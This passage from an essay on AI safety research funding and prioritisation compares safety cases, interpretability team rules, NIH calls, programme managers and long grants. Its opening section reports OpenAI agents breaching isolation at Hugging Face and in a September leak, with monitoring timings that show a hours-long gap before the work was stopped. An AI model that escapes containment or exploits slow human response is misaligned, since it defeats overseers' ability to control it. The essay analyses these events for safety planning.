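OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so its safety argument at that stage depends on isolation and monitoring. It has its strongest models repeatedly try to break the isolation, which is the sort of work a safety case should prompt. But a company can often repair a safety argument with whatever tool is quickest. It may be able to justify the next training run by strengthening the barriers, without anyone learning how to align a model, and this could happen run after run.

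Incidents also seem to have exposed gaps that OpenAI had not found through its own reasoning. After its agents breached Hugging Face in July, OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all staff use of models with access to tools. In the September leak, its monitoring detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a clear technical improvement, but it does not shorten the time people take to give the order.

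OpenAI's account shows that incidents changed its safeguards, but not that written safety cases have changed which research it chooses. The requirement to write safety cases is too new for anyone to tell whether they have. Writing and reviewing them also takes people's time and may delay training, though it's hard to estimate by how much.

### Google DeepMind's working rules

The rules that Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends take less effort and apply to single projects. A team should first name its real goal, such as finding out whether a future model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Since nobody can test that directly, the team picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. The team should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie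 now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives people carefully.

The team's rule is to try the simplest method first, even on problems it chose because it thought only interpretability would work on them. Of all the rules, this one does the most to make a team less attached to its tools, because it can end a project before anyone has used those tools.

The rules also limit open-ended exploration. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and drops it if it shows no early promise. At the end of the exploration period, researchers should look for a proxy task on which their findings help, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, the team advises at most one extension, also with a fixed end.

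The team deliberately leaves a loophole by letting researchers choose the proxy task after they have the finding. A group could start with its favourite tool, discover something odd, and then search for a task that makes the discovery look useful. The task would still test the result, but it would have had no influence on the choice of project.

Choosing the task afterwards also makes lucky results more likely. Suppose a worthless finding has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one task. If researchers try it on 20 unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one apparent success is

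1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If they must also repeat the success on fresh data, the chance falls to about 5%. A team can therefore explore freely and still protect itself, as long as it reports how many tasks it tried and repeats the test.

The evidence for these rules is one team's experience, mainly with sparse autoencoders. The team had no comparison group, and it wrote the rules after the disappointing work they would supposedly have shortened.

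A two-week limit could also end work on a good idea that needs longer. The team acknowledges this risk for some subjects, such as designing new kinds of models, and says researchers may instead decide at the two-week point whether to continue. It thinks more researchers persist too long than give up too early, but gives no count to support this.

### Calls for proposals on named problems

A funder that wants work on a neglected danger can invite applications on it. How well this works depends on how willing researchers are to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured that willingness at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which regularly invites applications on topics it has chosen. He compared the topic of each call with scientists' earlier work, looked at who applied, and estimated how the response varied with the money on offer.

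Scientists mostly applied for funding that matched the work they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the call had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. If 1,000 scientists were ranked by how closely their work matched a call, the top ten would very likely account for many of the applications, while the scientist ranked 200th would probably not apply. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but had much less effect than similarity.

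According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), an earlier version of the study found that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size qualitatively small. These figures imply an ordinary grant of about $330,000 a year. At this price, the $40 million that Coefficient Giving expected to spend on its 2025 call would cover the extra cost of changing 40 scientists' directions by that amount for one year.

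AI researchers may cost less to move, because they can often start a new project without building a new laboratory, or more, because companies compete for them. The $1 million figure is therefore not a usable estimate for AI safety, but the study gives good reason to doubt that a funder can redirect a field just by announcing a topic.

A call can still be worth the money, because Myers estimates in the published version that more productive scientists pursue these targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. On that evidence, a call works largely by attracting good people whose work is already close to the problem. If nobody's work is close, a funder might do better to reach people before they specialise, through fellowships and courses. The American Economic Association's summary stresses that changing direction is costly once a career has begun.

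NIH also separates judging the quality of applications from deciding which ones to fund, while safety funders often combine the two. Myers explains in an appendix that panels of specialists in a scientific area review the applications, which then compete for money within institutes that mostly deal with particular diseases, such as cancer. A safety funder could similarly have interpretability specialists judge the quality of interpretability proposals, while keeping separate budgets for theft, deception and misuse.

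Even with that arrangement, disease does not fully determine how NIH spends its money. Stoeger and colleagues found that features related to ease of study predicted NIH's spending on individual genes better than the genes' known links to disease did. Methods can therefore still influence which projects are chosen when a funder names the problems. Congress and lobbying for particular diseases also influence which problems NIH names in its calls (see the appendix).

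### Programme managers with a portfolio

A funder can go further and put one person in charge of a problem, as the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) famously does. Its programme managers serve for a few years, define a technical goal, choose a set of projects that might together achieve it, and can stop the ones that fail. In principle, a manager can fund rival methods for the same goal and shift money between them as results come in. This is difficult for a committee that judges each proposal separately.

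Much of this model's reputation comes from success stories. America's wartime medical research, which mostly aimed to solve specific problems quickly, helped bring about the mass production of penicillin. We can't tell from such cases how many similar programmes achieved nothing, or what the same people would have done under another system.

A study of ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, has a better design. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme, and other clean-technology start-ups. The agency's start-ups had a clear advantage in patenting over every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but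 not significantly better than other clean-technology start-ups.

Twenty-five companies is a small sample, and the agency may have picked ones that would have patented more anyway. The study also cannot separate the effect of the managers' authority from the effect of the money. Its findings are less certain to apply to AI safety, because a manager in charge of preventing deception cannot measure progress as well as a manager at an energy agency can measure how much energy a battery stores.

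The arrangement also concentrates power. If a manager arrives with a favourite method, an entire portfolio may depend on it, so the choice of manager could matter as much as the choice of research directors does at Resolution. Short terms limit the damage but make participation more fluid.

### Long, flexible grants

Some funders choose good scientists and let them decide what to study. The best-known evaluation of this approach is *Incentives and Creativity* by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), which studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute gave them at least five years of support, was lenient at the first review and let them change direction. NIH grants, by contrast, were shorter and required applicants to describe their projects in detail.

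Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 of the institute's scientists with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH funding. They weighted the groups to make them similar and tracked changes in each scientist's output. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more that ranked among the top 1% for citations. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, and their research topics changed more.

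This comparison is stronger than anything available for the changes inside organisations. But the institute may have spotted promise that past publications did not reveal, and its scientists received more generous support as well as more freedom. Citations are also a doubtful measure of how much a paper contributes to safety, because researchers can cite a paper heavily for improving a popular method that does little to reduce risk.

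Interruptions to funding clearly harm laboratories. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were renewed late. Over a two-year period around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mainly by spending less on employees. Laboratories with other grants cut less. Many safety nonprofits depend on a single funder, so a late renewal could break up a team whose skills took years to build.

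Long grants make it harder for a funder to respond to new dangers. A five-year grant awarded in early 2022 would have begun before ChatGPT came out and would still be running. The funder can only hope that the researcher notices a new danger and either has the skills to work on it or is interested enough to learn them.

### Keeping a share for method-led work

Even a funder that cares only about reducing risk has reasons not to tie all its money to named problems. Exploration can be worthwhile if there is enough time, and people cannot always predict what a method will be good for. About half of the patents from additional NIH funding are for diseases other than the one it was meant for.

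Safety research has similar examples. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* mentions computational mechanics, a theory from outside AI safety whose relevance to interpretability became clear only after people deliberately worked to connect the two. A call for proposals on detecting deception would probably not have reached specialists in computational mechanics.

The earlier version of Myers's study found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar at the time. If that were true of AI safety, moving a little money between them would make little difference, and a funder would have no strong reason to eliminate either. According to *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process*, the best way to organise decisions depends on the task. A disorderly search is better suited to a problem whose good solutions are scattered among bad ones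 than to routine work such as protecting a data centre.

This evidence doesn't establish how large the share should be. A funder that expects dangerous systems within two years should presumably reserve less than one that expects them in ten. Funders should probably keep the reserved money in a separate, openly labelled budget. Applicants could then write that they have a promising method but don't yet know what it is for, and the funder could judge them on their ability and on how quickly they might find out.

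### When the problem statement becomes a formality

Without such a budget, a rule that every project must name a risk may only lead people to name risks for projects they have already chosen. In the earlier example, the team that chose to study deception because it already had the software would fill in the form truthfully and run the same project. Such cases are harder to detect when staff help applicants improve their theories of change.

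Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company under pressure to release a model could make a similar mistake, particularly if the people writing the safety case already know which answer their managers want.

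A funder can test whether the problems named in proposals shape the experiments. It could take 20 approved proposals that use the same method, remove the stated problem from each, and ask reviewers to identify it from a list of four problems. Guessing would give about 5 correct answers, so if reviewers got only 6 right, the experiments would be much the same whatever risk the applicants had named. If they got 16 right, the problems would have shaped the experiments, though they might not have determined the choice of method.

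It also helps if an organisation records and dates the problem before it invites proposals, because nobody can then adjust the problem to suit the winning proposal. The organisation should record the projects it rejects or stops for failing to address the risk. If it has recorded none after several years, the requirement is probably a formality.

### Ranking the remedies

No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on an AI safety organisation. The ranking below is therefore based on how well evidence from elsewhere supports each one, and every application to AI safety is an inference.

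| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, flexible grants | Matched comparison of biologists | 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations | More flops, and little control over the subject |
| 2 | Calls on named problems | Statistical study of applications to NIH | Attract people already close to the topic, but move others very little | About $1 million a year per scientist for a small change of direction (2018 estimate) |
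| 3 | Programme managers | Comparison of 25 energy start-ups with similar companies | More patents, mixed business results | One person's favourite method can dominate |
| 4 | Lower load | Simulation, a queueing model and questionnaires | Flight and oversight fall from 70% to 45% when a moderate load halves | Some problems get no attention |
| 5 | Safety cases | Experience in other industries and at OpenAI | Not measured | Staff time, delay and false confidence |
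| 6 | Google DeepMind's working rules | One team's experience | Not measured | May end slow but promising work |
| 7 | Restricted access | Simulations that contradict each other | Share of choices that resolve problems rises from 0.26 to 0.58 in one, unsolved problems increase in the other | Problems wait longer |
| 8 | Deadlines | Scattered experience | Not measured | Favour work that existing tools can finish in time |
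| 9 | Risk owners without a method | Reasoning | Unknown | Owners may be unable to judge the methods |

The evidence is strongest for long grants, but they do the least to make researchers start from a risk. They improved the output of scientists who chose their own subjects, which strengthens the case for letting able people follow their methods and curiosity. The study of NIH's calls is more relevant to a funder that wants a particular danger addressed, and it suggests looking for people who are already close to the problem.

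Weak evidence matters less when a remedy takes little money or effort and is easy to reverse. A team can start trying the simplest method first as soon as next week, and an institute can set a date to return to a postponed problem without spending anything. Giving one manager control of a large portfolio, or stopping all work that lacks a named risk, would be much harder to undo and needs better evidence.

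Funders could produce some of that evidence themselves. IFP, an American science policy think tank, has called for trials inside research funders, and notes that the Metascience Unit at UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, already runs them. The Alignment Project attracts enough applications for such a trial. In a later round, UK AISI could give half the applicants, chosen at random, a list of dangers and the other half a list of methods, while keeping the funding and reviewers the same for both groups. Independent experts who did not know which list an applicant had seen could then judge how well each proposal addressed a serious risk. The institute would learn within months whether the wording of a call changes what people propose, but finding out whether the work made any AI system safer would take much longer.
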